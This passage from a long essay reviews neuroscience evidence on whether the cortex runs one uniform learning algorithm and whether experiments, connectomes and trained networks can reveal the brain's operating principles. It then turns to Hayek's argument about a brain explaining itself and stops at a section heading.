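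Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported in 2000 that many neurons in this rewired auditory cortex responded best to lines at a particular angle, as neurons in the visual cortex do. These rewired neurons were about as selective as normal visual neurons, and those that preferred similar angles lay close together. But the map of preferred angles was less orderly than in the visual cortex, and the sideways connections between neurons were less regular.

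Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then asked whether the ferrets could use these signals to see. They rewired only one side of the brain and trained the animals to go to one spout for a reward after a light and to another after a sound. During training, the light appeared where the normal side of the brain would process it. When the researchers later showed a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. They treated signals in their auditory cortex as something they saw, although this vision was less sharp than normal.

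Blindness provides a natural test of whether the visual cortex can process touch. In 1996, Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found that the visual cortex of people blind from an early age became active when they read Braille. A year later, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues found that briefly disrupting the visual cortex with magnetic pulses made blind readers make more mistakes, but had no such effect on sighted people reading raised letters by touch. Doctors have also described a woman, blind from birth, who lost the ability to read Braille after strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides.

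The ferret experiments show that an area's input strongly shapes its circuits. Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Tom Dean argue in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* that they are weaker evidence for one procedure across the whole cortex. Vision and hearing may both rely on recognising patterns, so their areas could share a method that areas for planning lack. The rewired cortex also kept some of its original properties. In addition, the growing fibres followed chemical signals that the visual and auditory pathways share, and those signals might not lead them to the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead used for planning. In 2014, Marcus and his co-authors knew of no published experiment that had sent visual input there successfully.

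Studies of blind people partly answer the first of these complaints. In 2011, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that in adults blind from birth, parts of the visual cortex responded to spoken sentences, and responded more strongly when the words formed a meaningful sentence. Understanding a sentence seems very different from detecting edges. But the scans cannot show whether these areas learned language by the same procedure as the usual language areas. In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argue that in many famous cases of this kind, losing a sense only made existing abilities and connections more noticeable. For example, when sighted volunteers wore blindfolds for five days, their visual cortex began to respond to touch, and five days is too short for much new long-distance wiring to form.

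### A catalogue of computations

In *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, who worked at Google, asked whether the search for a single cortical circuit was misguided. After nearly four decades, researchers still did not agree on what the circuit was or what it computed. The three proposed instead that the cortex contains many kinds of building block, like the basic instructions of a computer chip, and that areas combine them differently. They offered a list as a preliminary guess. It included these entries:

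| Operation | What it does | Where it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Gain control | Adjusts a neuron's response to suit the activity around it | Many areas |
| Working memory | Keeps information active after the input has stopped | Prefrontal cortex |
| Sequencing | Produces events in the right order | Language and motor areas |
| Variable binding | Ties a role, such as the subject of a sentence, to whatever fills it | Prefrontal cortex and other higher areas |

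Marcus and colleagues also collected differences between cortical areas. The average pyramidal neuron in the prefrontal cortex can have up to 23 times as many dendritic spines, the small bumps that receive most excitatory signals, as one in the primary visual cortex. The mix of inhibitory neurons also differs, with one type making up about three quarters of them in the primary visual cortex and another being the most common in the prefrontal cortex. In the motor cortex, the main local connections run from the upper layers down to layer 5, but the primary sensory areas also have prominent connections that run upwards. Marcus and colleagues suggest that chemical labels on neurons could guide the last stage of wiring differently in each area, even where the overall anatomy looks the same.

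These differences are real, but the list mostly describes what an adult cortex does, and a general learner might acquire many of those abilities. Variable binding is an example. To understand "the dog chased the cat", a person has to keep track of which animal did the chasing. Marcus and colleagues describe several circuits that might do this, and in 2014 they could reasonably say that artificial networks had made little progress with language or reasoning. Today's language models track such roles well, though most consist of one kind of processing block repeated dozens of times, with no part designed specifically for subjects and objects. A uniform architecture can therefore support language and a good deal of reasoning, although the cortex may do it differently.

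Byrnes wrote a reply to the three in 2020, *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, but later added a warning that it contains mistakes. Marblestone's emphasis has also changed. In Asterisk, he describes the structure of the cortex as relatively simple and consistent, and compares the cortex to an untrained network that could learn to drive or produce language.

### One circuit with different settings

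Xiao-Jing Wang, a theoretical neuroscientist, offers a way to reconcile the repeated circuit with the differences between areas. In *Macroscopic gradients of synaptic excitation and inhibition in the neocortex* (2020), he treats the areas as versions of one local circuit whose properties, such as the strength of excitation, change gradually across the cortex, and these gradual changes can have abrupt effects.

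A small model shows how. Let *r* be the activity of a group of neurons, and let *w* be how strongly they excite one another:

*r* (next) = tanh(*w* × *r*)

The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and keeps large ones below 1. Suppose a brief input raises *r* to 1 and then stops.

| Step | Activity with *w* = 0.8 | Activity with *w* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
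| 10 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

When activity is weak, each step roughly multiplies it by *w*. If *w* is below 1, the circuit's response to an input dies away and leaves no record of it. If *w* is above 1, the activity settles at a steady level, which serves as a record that the input occurred. The same equation thus produces two behaviors that an observer might list as different computations, one for perception and one for working memory. Marcus and colleagues themselves report that neurons in frontal areas connect to one another much more often than neurons in the primary sensory cortex do, and that their activity lasts longer.

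The model also weakens Byrnes's argument from gradual anatomy, because a smooth change in structure does not guarantee a smooth change in what the circuit computes. A builder who had the right equation but the wrong value of *w* would get a working memory circuit that fails to retain information, so she would still have to find suitable settings for each area, by measurement or by trial.

### Before the eyes open

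David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in 1963 that neurons in the visual cortex of very young kittens with no experience of patterned vision already responded to lines, and that some were selective for lines at a particular angle. This looks like innate knowledge of edges, which would count against the idea that the cortex starts with nothing useful.

But an animal that has not used its eyes may still have had something to learn from, because bursts of activity called retinal waves sweep across the retina before the eyes open, without any light. Neighbouring cells fire together, much as they do later when an edge moves across the scene. Mark Albert, Adam Schnabel and David Field showed in 2008 that a standard learning program could develop edge detectors from simulated patterns of this kind, similar to those it develops from photographs. In 2021, Xinxin Ge and colleagues found that late retinal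 waves in mice tend to travel in the direction the scene will move when the mouse runs forward. The waves seem to have evolved to give the brain patterns to learn from before the eyes open.

Chemical signals also guide fibres from the eye to roughly the right places, so that neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the brain. Some early selectivity appears before the detailed wiring does. Ho Ko and colleagues (2013) recorded from the visual cortex of young mice and then tested which neurons were connected. When the eyes opened, the neurons already had clear preferences, but those with the same preference were no more likely to be connected than others. They became more likely to be connected over the following days.

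Zhuokun Ding and colleagues found the adult form of this pattern on a much larger scale in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025). They compared neurons' responses with their connections in about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's cortex. Neurons that responded to similar features were more likely to connect, both within the primary visual cortex and between it and neighbouring areas. Artificial networks that the researchers trained on a simple task developed the same pattern. This is good evidence for a common wiring rule across those areas, but they are all visual, so the finding also fits Marcus's view that sensory areas share a design that other areas may lack.

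### Where the innate information sits

Byrnes debated these findings with a neuroscientist in the comments on his post. The neuroscientist said that cortical uniformity is a useful idea but not literally true, which Byrnes accepted. The neuroscientist's stronger objection was that learning everything from scratch would be too slow. Edges have been part of the visual world for as long as animals have had eyes, so the neuroscientist thought evolution would have favored a cortex already partly prepared to process them.

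Byrnes replied that a learner can start with random connections and still have a strong inductive bias, as a convolutional network does. He also argued that evolution could not have usefully set the fine connections in parts of the cortex where inputs mix at random.

The commenter doubted that the mixing is random in the cortex. Nearby neurons in an input layer tend to have similar properties, and their connections to the next layer are organised. Neurons prefer particular angles even if an experimenter keeps an animal's eyelids shut from birth. Byrnes asked whether this would be true without retinal waves. The commenter answered that blocking the waves damages the cortex substantially, and that mice with a mutation that makes the waves less coordinated have disrupted visual responses and fail to follow moving stripes. This supports Byrnes's view, since it suggests that much of the early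 structure depends on activity, though it cannot show that all of it does.

Byrnes and the commenter eventually agreed that innate information could be in the learning rule, the layout or the initial strengths of the connections. Byrnes puts it in the rule and the layout. The commenter suspected that some is in the initial strengths too, and questioned whether the distinction means much in a developing brain, where activity is already adding and removing connections. A learning rule whose first step set every connection to its adult value would technically learn from scratch. The commenter still thought it conceivable that a program that learned from scratch could end up working much like the brain, and that the shortcuts evolution put in the cortex are not strictly necessary.

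That concession matters more to a builder than the remaining disagreement. Artificial vision networks usually learn to detect edges early in training, so an engineer could leave out an innate edge detector and lose little. Leaving out a learning rule would be harder, because the machine could not make up for it with practice. The commenter's objection would be serious for the engineer if the cortex started with connections that no machine could learn in a reasonable time, but neither side gave an example of such connections. Settling this question would not establish that the cortex is uniform, which is a separate claim.

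### What cell types can show

Two atlases published in 2023 classified the cells of the whole mouse brain by which genes they use. Zizhen Yao and colleagues at the Allen Institute sorted about four million cells into 5,322 clusters. A group including Fei Chen used different methods and found about 5,000. In both atlases, much of the variety was in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. An earlier Allen Institute survey of the mouse cortex and hippocampal region had found fewer than 400 types, although its sorting was not exactly comparable.

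Marblestone takes this pattern as evidence for Byrnes's two subsystems, but the number of cell types is only indirect evidence about algorithms. The hypothalamus controls hormones and uses many different chemical messengers, so it might need many cell types even if its rules were simple. Two cells of the same type can also do different jobs because they connect to different neighbours. In an artificial network, for example, all the neurons may be of one type and still do different jobs. The number of clusters also depends on how finely the researchers divide the cells.

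Comparisons within the cortex are more useful for testing uniformity, and their results are mixed. In 2018, Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues compared the visual cortex of mice with a frontal area that helps to plan movements. The two areas shared most types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron appeared in only one of them. In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues found the same 24 broad classes of cell in eight areas of the human cortex, but in different proportions. The primary visual cortex was the most unusual of the eight. The cortex therefore looks more uniform when its cells are sorted into broad classes than when they are sorted into finer types. Neither comparison shows whether the excitatory neurons in two areas learn differently.

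### Two learning rules in one neuron

Measuring learning itself gives more direct evidence. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning* (2025), William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama watched individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning to press a lever. Synapses on the dendrites that reach towards the surface of the cortex tended to strengthen if they were active together with their neighbours, while those on the dendrites near the cell body tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron itself fired.

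A single neuron can therefore follow at least two rules, so the cortex can't be uniform in the sense that every synapse learns in the same way. All areas could still use the same small set of rules in the same places. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment in the visual and prefrontal cortex while the animals learn tasks that depend on those areas. If the same two rules appeared in all three areas, that would be much stronger evidence for a single procedure than similar layers or shared cell types are. If each area had its own rules, a builder would need something closer to Marcus's catalogue, even if many of the operations now on his list turned out to be learned.

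## Whether experiments on brains can reveal the principles

Neuroscientists can now watch single synapses strengthen while a mouse learns, but they still have to infer from such measurements how brains learn. It is hard to judge whether their usual methods are good enough to do this, because nobody knows the right answer for any brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods on a machine that people already understood.

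### A computer chip in place of a brain

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's early games console. A team called Visual6502 had stripped the casing off the chip, photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. With this wiring diagram, a program can simulate the chip accurately enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were a laboratory animal's behaviours. They could record every transistor without error and interfere with any of them.

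Electrical engineering students learn that such a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, perhaps by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. Then it fetches the next instruction. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to this description.

| Method | What it returned |
|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor, although the chip has only one physical type |
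| Lesions (disabling one transistor at a time) | 1,565 transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 186 stopped only one |
| Tuning curves (relating a transistor's activity to the picture) | A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, though none of them was directly involved in setting it |
| Averaging the activity of a region | Rhythms that looked like brain waves but were by-products of the computation |
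| Testing whether one region's activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, but in Pitfall it missed an obvious one |
| Dimension reduction (summarising all the activity as a few patterns) | Six patterns, some of which followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory |

The lesions are the clearest example of how a correct result can mislead. If only Donkey Kong needs a particular transistor while starting up, a researcher might call it the Donkey Kong transistor, even though it belongs to some general circuit, such as an adder. Testing other games would produce a different list of transistors that only one game needs.

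Dimension reduction did better, because it found the clock and the read-write signal, which are real parts of the design. But someone who knows about both still doesn't know that the chip carries out instructions. Jonas and Kording could also compare their six patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, but no neuroscientist has such a list for a brain.

The chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, because it has only one kind of part and does exactly the same thing every time. Engineers also know how a transistor responds, so the researchers could use the wiring diagram to run a perfect copy of the chip. This gave them the equivalent of a whole brain emulation, with unlimited data from it, but the standard analyses still did not explain how the chip worked.

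### Replies to the chip study

Terry Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He said a computer's software is separate from its hardware, but in a brain the software is the hardware, and learning changes it. This is a good objection to treating games as the processor's behaviours, because the rules of Donkey Kong were on a cartridge, and no experiment on the processor's transistors alone could have explained the game.

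*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, by a neuroscientist who blogs as vigji, takes the objection further. Engineers design each layer of a computer so that people working on other layers can ignore it. A games programmer never thinks about transistors, and the activity of one transistor isn't tied to events on the screen. Learning, which has no such layers, adjusts connections little by little according to how well the whole system does. This seems to produce parts whose activity corresponds to things in the world. Some neurons in the human brain, for example, respond to pictures of one particular actress. Researchers who apply similar methods to trained artificial networks also find units with recognisable meanings, and can change a network's output in predictable ways by adjusting them.

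If vigji is right, the methods should work better on brains than on the chip. But finding a neuron that responds to an actress does not explain how the brain came to recognise her, and vigji concedes that nobody understands brains or language models the way people understand how a key starts an engine.

Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, describes a method that Jonas and Kording left out. An experimenter could set the inputs of a single transistor and watch its output, then do the same with a handful of transistors to discover the basic logic gates, and then move up to an adder. Neuroscientists can already stimulate small groups of neurons in a young zebrafish in this way. But Benster cautions that a brain may not divide into modules as a chip does, and without knowing where a module begins and ends, an experimenter cannot know which inputs to control.

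Jonas drew a different lesson, telling Science News that researchers need testable theories as well as large datasets. If he and Kording had suspected that the chip contained adders, they could have looked for them.

Research on the fly's sense of direction shows how much a theory can help. In the 1990s, theorists proposed that a brain could use a ring of neurons, one for each direction, to track which way an animal is facing. Neurons close together in the ring excite each other and those farther apart inhibit each other, so only one bump of activity can survive. When the animal turns, other neurons push the bump around the ring. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found such a bump in a ring-shaped part of the fruit fly's brain, and it moved as the fly turned, even in the dark. Two years later, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to start a second bump elsewhere in the ring,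 and the original died away, as the theory predicts.

Experiments on brains can clearly reveal some principles, such as the one brains use to keep track of a heading, which an engineer can write as a short program. But this task is unusually well defined. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, observe that many of neuroscience's successes involve similarly well-defined tasks, and that nobody can yet describe what the brain does in vision or language as precisely.

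### The worm

John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, after about 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through printed microscope images. The diagram contained roughly 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 junctions where electrical current passes directly between cells. Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms, but nobody has a complete working model of one.

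Zanichelli and colleagues describe the main attempts to simulate the worm. OpenWorm, which volunteers launched in 2011, joins a simulated nervous system to a simulated body. The model can crawl, but it cannot yet learn or find food by smell, and its body sends no information back to its neurons. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project borrowed many values from other animals. BAAIWorm, from 2024, includes feedback from the body and the surroundings and reproduces the worm's zigzag path. Researchers also lack the recordings they need to check such models, because they can follow only about half of a moving worm's neurons at once, for minutes at a time.

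*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the wiring predicts what the neurons do. The researchers engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to a pulse of light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron in a worm's head and watched the others. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

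They then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram. The number of synapses set the strength of each connection, and data on which genes each neuron uses suggested whether it would excite or inhibit its target. Pairs with a strong predicted response did tend to have a stronger real one. But the overall fit was poor by the usual measure:

*R*² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)

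A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The worm model scored below 0. Randi and colleagues then adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections to fit their own measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals called neuropeptides, which drift through the tissue to cells that the neurons do not touch. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of cell would not react to it. All three reacted strongly. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, the reactions were weak or absent. Neuropeptides can even reverse the effect of a synapse. The neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with one chemical, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases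 a neuropeptide.

The mutants' activity matched the wiring better than normal worms' activity did, but the match was still poor, so neuropeptides cannot fully explain the mismatch. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing that may be wrong. The worms were in an unnatural state, because the researchers held them still and the added genes had made them sluggish. Peptides also drift across a worm's head quickly because it is tiny, whereas in a mammal's brain they may act more slowly or over a smaller part of it.

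Anyone who wants to copy a nervous system has to measure the signals that travel outside the synapses as well as the wiring. Randi and colleagues' map of measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. But some later models, including the one in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, still leave these signals out.

### Wiring plus a task

Wiring has been much more informative in the visual system of the fruit fly. A 2017 wiring diagram had not settled the argument about how the fly detects motion. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, got more out of such data by adding an assumption about what the circuit is for. They worked in five steps:

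1. They collected the known connections among 64 types of cell, including how many synapses join each type to the others and whether these excite or inhibit.
2. The fly's visual system repeats the same column of cells hundreds of times, so they copied the pattern across a whole model eye. This gave about 45,000 neurons and 1.5 million connections.
3. They listed what the wiring does not show, such as how strong a synapse is and how quickly a cell responds. All cells of one type shared the same values, which left only 734 unknown numbers.
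4. They showed the model short film clips and adjusted the 734 numbers until a small extra network could tell from the model's activity how each part of the picture was moving.
5. They compared the model's neurons with published recordings from real flies, which they had not used in the training.

The equation for a model neuron shows where each quantity came from. If *V* is the neuron's voltage, then

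*τ* × (rate of change of *V*) = −*V* + *V*₀ + sum over inputs of (± *n* × *s* × *a*)

Here *a* is the activity of an input cell and *n* is the number of synapses it makes. The value of *n* came from microscope images, and the plus or minus sign came from knowledge of the chemicals each cell type uses. Training set the remaining values, which were the synapse strength *s*, the resting voltage *V*₀ and the time *τ* that the cell takes to respond.

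The model's predictions agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies. For example, the fly has cells called T4, which respond to moving bright edges, and T5, which respond to moving dark ones. Each type has four subtypes, which respond most strongly to four different directions of motion. The researchers gave the model no information about these responses, but its T4 and T5 cells developed them. The researchers trained 50 versions of the model from different starting values. The versions did not all reach the same solution, but those that were better at detecting motion tended to match the real cells more closely.

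If every neuron could connect to every other, many different networks could detect motion, and we would have no reason to expect a trained one to resemble the fly's. Real neurons connect to only a small fraction of the others, which rules out most of those networks. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial networks whose activity they already knew, and the method worked better when the connections were sparse.

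The method also works only if someone knows what the circuit does. Biologists had studied motion vision in flies for decades, so the researchers could choose a sensible task. Nobody can do that yet for most of the human cortex. The training also can't show how a fly's visual system comes to have the right settings, since it is just an engineer's way of finding the values that evolution and development produced. So the method can reveal how a finished circuit computes, but someone who wants to build a mind that learns also needs to know how a circuit acquires its settings.

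### Understanding how a network learns

Kording had helped to show how little the standard methods reveal about a finished device. Two years later, he and Timothy Lillicrap proposed a different goal, in which researchers would count a neural network as understood when they know its architecture (the layout), its objective (the quantity that learning improves) and its learning rule, even if they cannot explain its trained weights. Anyone with those three things and the training data can produce a new network that works.

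This standard suits Byrnes's kind of builder well, because it requires only the operating principles. It would not satisfy a neurologist who wants to know why a patient can no longer name animals, because the answer depends on what that patient's brain has learned.

Experiments on the fruit fly have come close to meeting the standard for one simple kind of learning. Flies use a brain region called the mushroom body to learn which smells to avoid. Each smell activates a small share of the region's roughly 2,000 neurons on each side of the brain. Those neurons connect to a few output neurons that make the fly approach or avoid the smell. If an electric shock follows a smell, certain neurons release dopamine onto the connections that lead to approach. In 2015, Toshihide Hige and colleagues showed that dopamine weakens the connections that were active just before it arrived. When the fly next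 meets that smell, the signal to approach is weaker, so the fly turns away.

That account includes the layout, the training signal and the learning rule, and an engineer could program it in an afternoon. It doesn't need the exact wiring from the smell receptors to the 2,000 neurons, which differs from fly to fly. But the mushroom body is a favourable case. It has few kinds of cell, its learning changes one main set of synapses, and the dopamine neurons come from outside and are easy to find. A synapse in the cortex may be many steps away from the behaviour that learning improves, and researchers do not know which signal, if any, reaches it when it has contributed to a mistake.

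In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020), Aran Nayebi and colleagues tested whether recordings from a larger network could reveal its learning rule. They trained many artificial networks, each with one of four learning rules, and recorded summaries of how the weights and activity changed. A program could usually identify the rule from these summaries, even when the data were noisy and covered only some of the units. Jonas and Kording recommend this kind of check, in which researchers already know the right answer. But the program only had to choose among four rules, and nobody knows whether the brain's rule is one that researchers have already proposed.

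### How many biological details matter

Whittington and Dorrell think most of the brain's biology probably has no effect on which algorithms the brain uses, which would make the search for principles easier. They separate details that limit the choice of algorithm from details that just help any algorithm to run. For example, a computer needs chemically treated silicon, but the treatment doesn't limit which programs the computer can run, whereas the amount of memory does.

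They think two of the important details are that a neuron cannot fire at a rate below zero and that firing costs energy. A small calculation shows how these can determine what single neurons respond to. Suppose two neurons have to represent two unrelated quantities, *u* and *v*, and each can take any value from −1 to 1. Both of these schemes carry the same information:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Average firing of each |
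|---|---|---|---|
| One quantity per neuron | *u* + 1 | *v* + 1 | 1 |
| Mixtures | (*u* + *v*)/√2 + √2 | (*u* − *v*)/√2 + √2 | 1.41 |

Each neuron needs a background rate high enough to keep its firing from going below zero. A mixture can fall as low as −√2 when both quantities are at an extreme together, so a neuron that encodes a mixture needs a higher background rate, which uses more energy. A brain that saves energy should therefore give each quantity its own neuron. If the two quantities were never extreme at the same time, the mixtures would use less energy. Whittington and Dorrell report that this kind of reasoning explains why some neurons respond to a single variable and others do not.

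Whittington and Dorrell guess that ion channels, dendrites, spikes, glia and brain rhythms play a smaller part in determining the brain's algorithms, at least in most of the cases researchers understand so far. Dettmers counted many of these details as computation that a machine would have to match. Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated", and most of their examples are from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. They also discuss how trained brain networks work and set aside how synapses learn. So even if they are right, a builder may still need to know a good deal of biology to find the learning rule.

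### Trained networks that resemble brains

Much of their evidence is that artificial networks, which lack nearly all of these details, often come to respond as brains do. Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues reported the best-known example in 2014. They recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys viewing thousands of images, and gave the same images to networks designed to recognise objects. For each recording site, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's units to the responses, then tested the fit on other images. The top layer of their best network explained about half of the predictable variation in the highest visual area. Networks that recognised objects more accurately tended to predict the neurons' responses better, although nobody had built them to predict neurons.

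In MIT School of Science's *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* (2018), DiCarlo said that decades of measuring neurons and proposing mathematical models had failed to uncover the brain's algorithms for vision. In his view, the breakthrough came when researchers built layered networks like those in the brain and trained them on tasks that people do well. Whittington and Dorrell list similar matches between trained networks and brains in hearing, planning and navigation. They add that researchers have used such networks to design images that make a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible, which is a stricter test of a network than matching old recordings.

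In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers, Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues argue that a network can predict brain activity even if it recognises objects in a different way from the brain. In ordinary photographs, shape, texture and background go together, so a network that recognises a cat by its fur could predict the activity of a brain area that recognises it by its outline. To find out which feature matters, an experimenter has to change one and keep the others the same. Robert Geirhos and colleagues did this in 2019 with pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People usually saw a cat, but standard networks usually answered "elephant". Bowers and colleagues say that networks also fail to reproduce many other findings from psychology experiments on vision.

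This is a strong argument against treating a high score on brain recordings as proof that a network and a brain use the same method. It is a weaker argument that trained networks can't become good models of the brain, because some of the failures have shrunk. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that a much larger network chose shape over texture in 87 per cent of such conflicts, compared with about 96 per cent for people. But a network that goes by shape may still find the shape differently from a person.

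In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete found a similar problem in one of Whittington and Dorrell's main examples. Grid cells are neurons that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves, and several groups had reported that networks develop them when trained to track their position. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained thousands of such networks. Most learned the task, but few developed grid cells, and those that did depended on particular choices the programmers made about the output. A resemblance that depends on such choices is poor evidence that the task alone explains why brains have grid cells. Whittington and Dorrell can reply that the right biological limits, such as energy costs, narrow the possibilities, but they have to show that researchers would have chosen those limits without knowing what result they needed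 to produce.

The fly model avoids part of this difficulty because each artificial neuron corresponds to a known type of cell, so researchers can compare the two directly. Yamins and colleagues instead had to search for a mixture of units that matched each recording, and a flexible search can make different systems look alike.

### What the new wiring maps have made possible

Until recently, the worm was the only animal whose adult nervous system researchers had mapped completely. In 2024, a large collaboration published the wiring of a whole adult fruit-fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in 2025. Maps of mammal brains still cover only small pieces. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest dense map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and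 523 million automatically detected synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of its neurons. A mapped piece of human cortex about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain, contains some 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104.

The fly map has already let researchers predict the results of experiments. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a simple model of the entire brain from the wiring and the chemicals that each neuron probably releases. They did not train it on any task. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and are needed for a fly to start feeding. The model also predicted which neurons would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and the researchers confirmed many of these predictions by activating the neurons in live flies.

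This success is compatible with the poor result in the worm because Shiu and colleagues asked an easier question. They asked which neurons take part in a reflex, whereas Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in every pair of neurons they could measure. A model can get a signal's main route right even if most of its synapse strengths are wrong. Many worm neurons also respond with smoothly varying voltages rather than spikes, so simple models of spiking cells suit them less well.

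Wiring maps of mammal brains have shown some general patterns, such as that neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect. Nobody has yet used such a map to work out how a piece of cortex learns. Electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules at a synapse, which affect how strong it is and how it changes. A map also captures only one moment in the life of one animal, and two different learning rules could have led to the same wiring. To tell the rules apart, researchers would need to know how the connections changed and what the animal was experiencing at the time.

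Larger maps will help with some of this. A map of an entire mouse brain would let researchers trace the long connections that may carry training signals to the cortex, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that storing it would take about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. A map of a human brain would need more than 2,000 times as much. They expect recordings of activity to lag far behind maps, because researchers can image a preserved brain for years, while a living one has to stay healthy during the experiment. They suggest combining measurements of wiring, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, fish and flies, using them to learn how to infer what a circuit does from its structure, and then applying the method to mammals.

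At a workshop in 2025, researchers who want to bring neuroscience and AI together asked how to make sense of the data the field already has. Their first answer, reported in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), was that they need suitable theories. The fly's compass and motion detectors support this answer, because in both cases researchers had a good idea of what the system did before they measured its parts. For the cortex, the most useful experiments would probably be ones for which rival learning rules predict different results. For example, some rules need a separate error signal to reach each neuron, while others need only a single broadcast reward signal. Researchers could look for these signals in animals learning a task, then block them to see whether learning stops.

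## Whether a group can understand what no member understands

Even if experiments can reveal the brain's operating principles, people must be able to understand them. An old objection is that they never will, because a brain simple enough for us to understand would be too simple to understand anything. If this is true only of a person working alone, a group might still understand the principles even though none of its members could.

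### Hayek's limit

In the last chapter of *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek made a version of this objection. He treated the brain as an apparatus that sorts events into classes, and explanation as building a model out of those classes. He argued that a sorting apparatus must be more complex than the things it sorts.

Hayek measures an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to. Suppose objects differ in ten yes-or-no properties. Ten answers describe any one object completely, but an apparatus that classifies the objects has to respond differently to each of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations. His example is a calculating machine that can show numbers up to 999,999,999. There are 500 million ways to get that total by adding two different numbers, and almost as many to get the number below it, so the machine can't display the number of different sums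 it can do. Similarly, Hayek concludes, a human brain can't fully explain how it works. A more complex brain might explain ours, but it couldn't explain itself.

He thinks we can still reach an "explanation of the principle", which covers what all things of a certain kind have in common. Someone who knows how clockwork turns a pair of hands at a constant speed understands clocks in this sense, but can't say exactly how fast a particular clock will run before it is built. Physicists can likewise know how waves form without predicting the shape of a particular wave.

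This is close to the distinction between modelling one particular brain and knowing how brains work in general. Hayek accepted that people who knew the principle might be able to build a machine that fully reproduced what the brain does. He saw no contradiction in this, since people already built calculating machines whose answers they couldn't foresee. So even if his argument is correct, it doesn't rule out building a mind from operating principles. But he also noted that most of us know the principle of a steam engine or an atomic bomb without being able to build one. Explanations of the principle can be more or less detailed, and a builder can't work out from his argument how much detail she needs.

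Hayek's argument is also flawed because it counts the properties of the object but the possible responses of the apparatus, which are different units. Ten on/off switches have 1,024 settings, so an apparatus with ten switches could respond differently to every combination of ten properties. If we measure both the same way, the apparatus need not be much more complex than the object.

Nobody can keep trillions of synapses in mind, and that limit is harder to deny. But people don't have to do all their thinking in their heads. Hayek's machine can't display the number of different sums of two numbers it can do, which is roughly 250 million billion, but a person with a pencil can work it out in a few minutes. People can also write down what they would otherwise forget, and use computers for calculations that would take a person many lifetimes.

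Hayek's own theory suggests that colleagues help too. *Science and The Sensory Order* describes science, by analogy with his account of the brain, as a system that classifies the world and holds more knowledge than the sum of what individuals contribute. A scientific community, with its libraries and computers, is more complex than any one brain, so Hayek's rule would let it explain one. It couldn't fully explain itself, but a builder only needs to know whether knowledge spread across many people can add up to a working machine.

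### Two watchmakers and a safe

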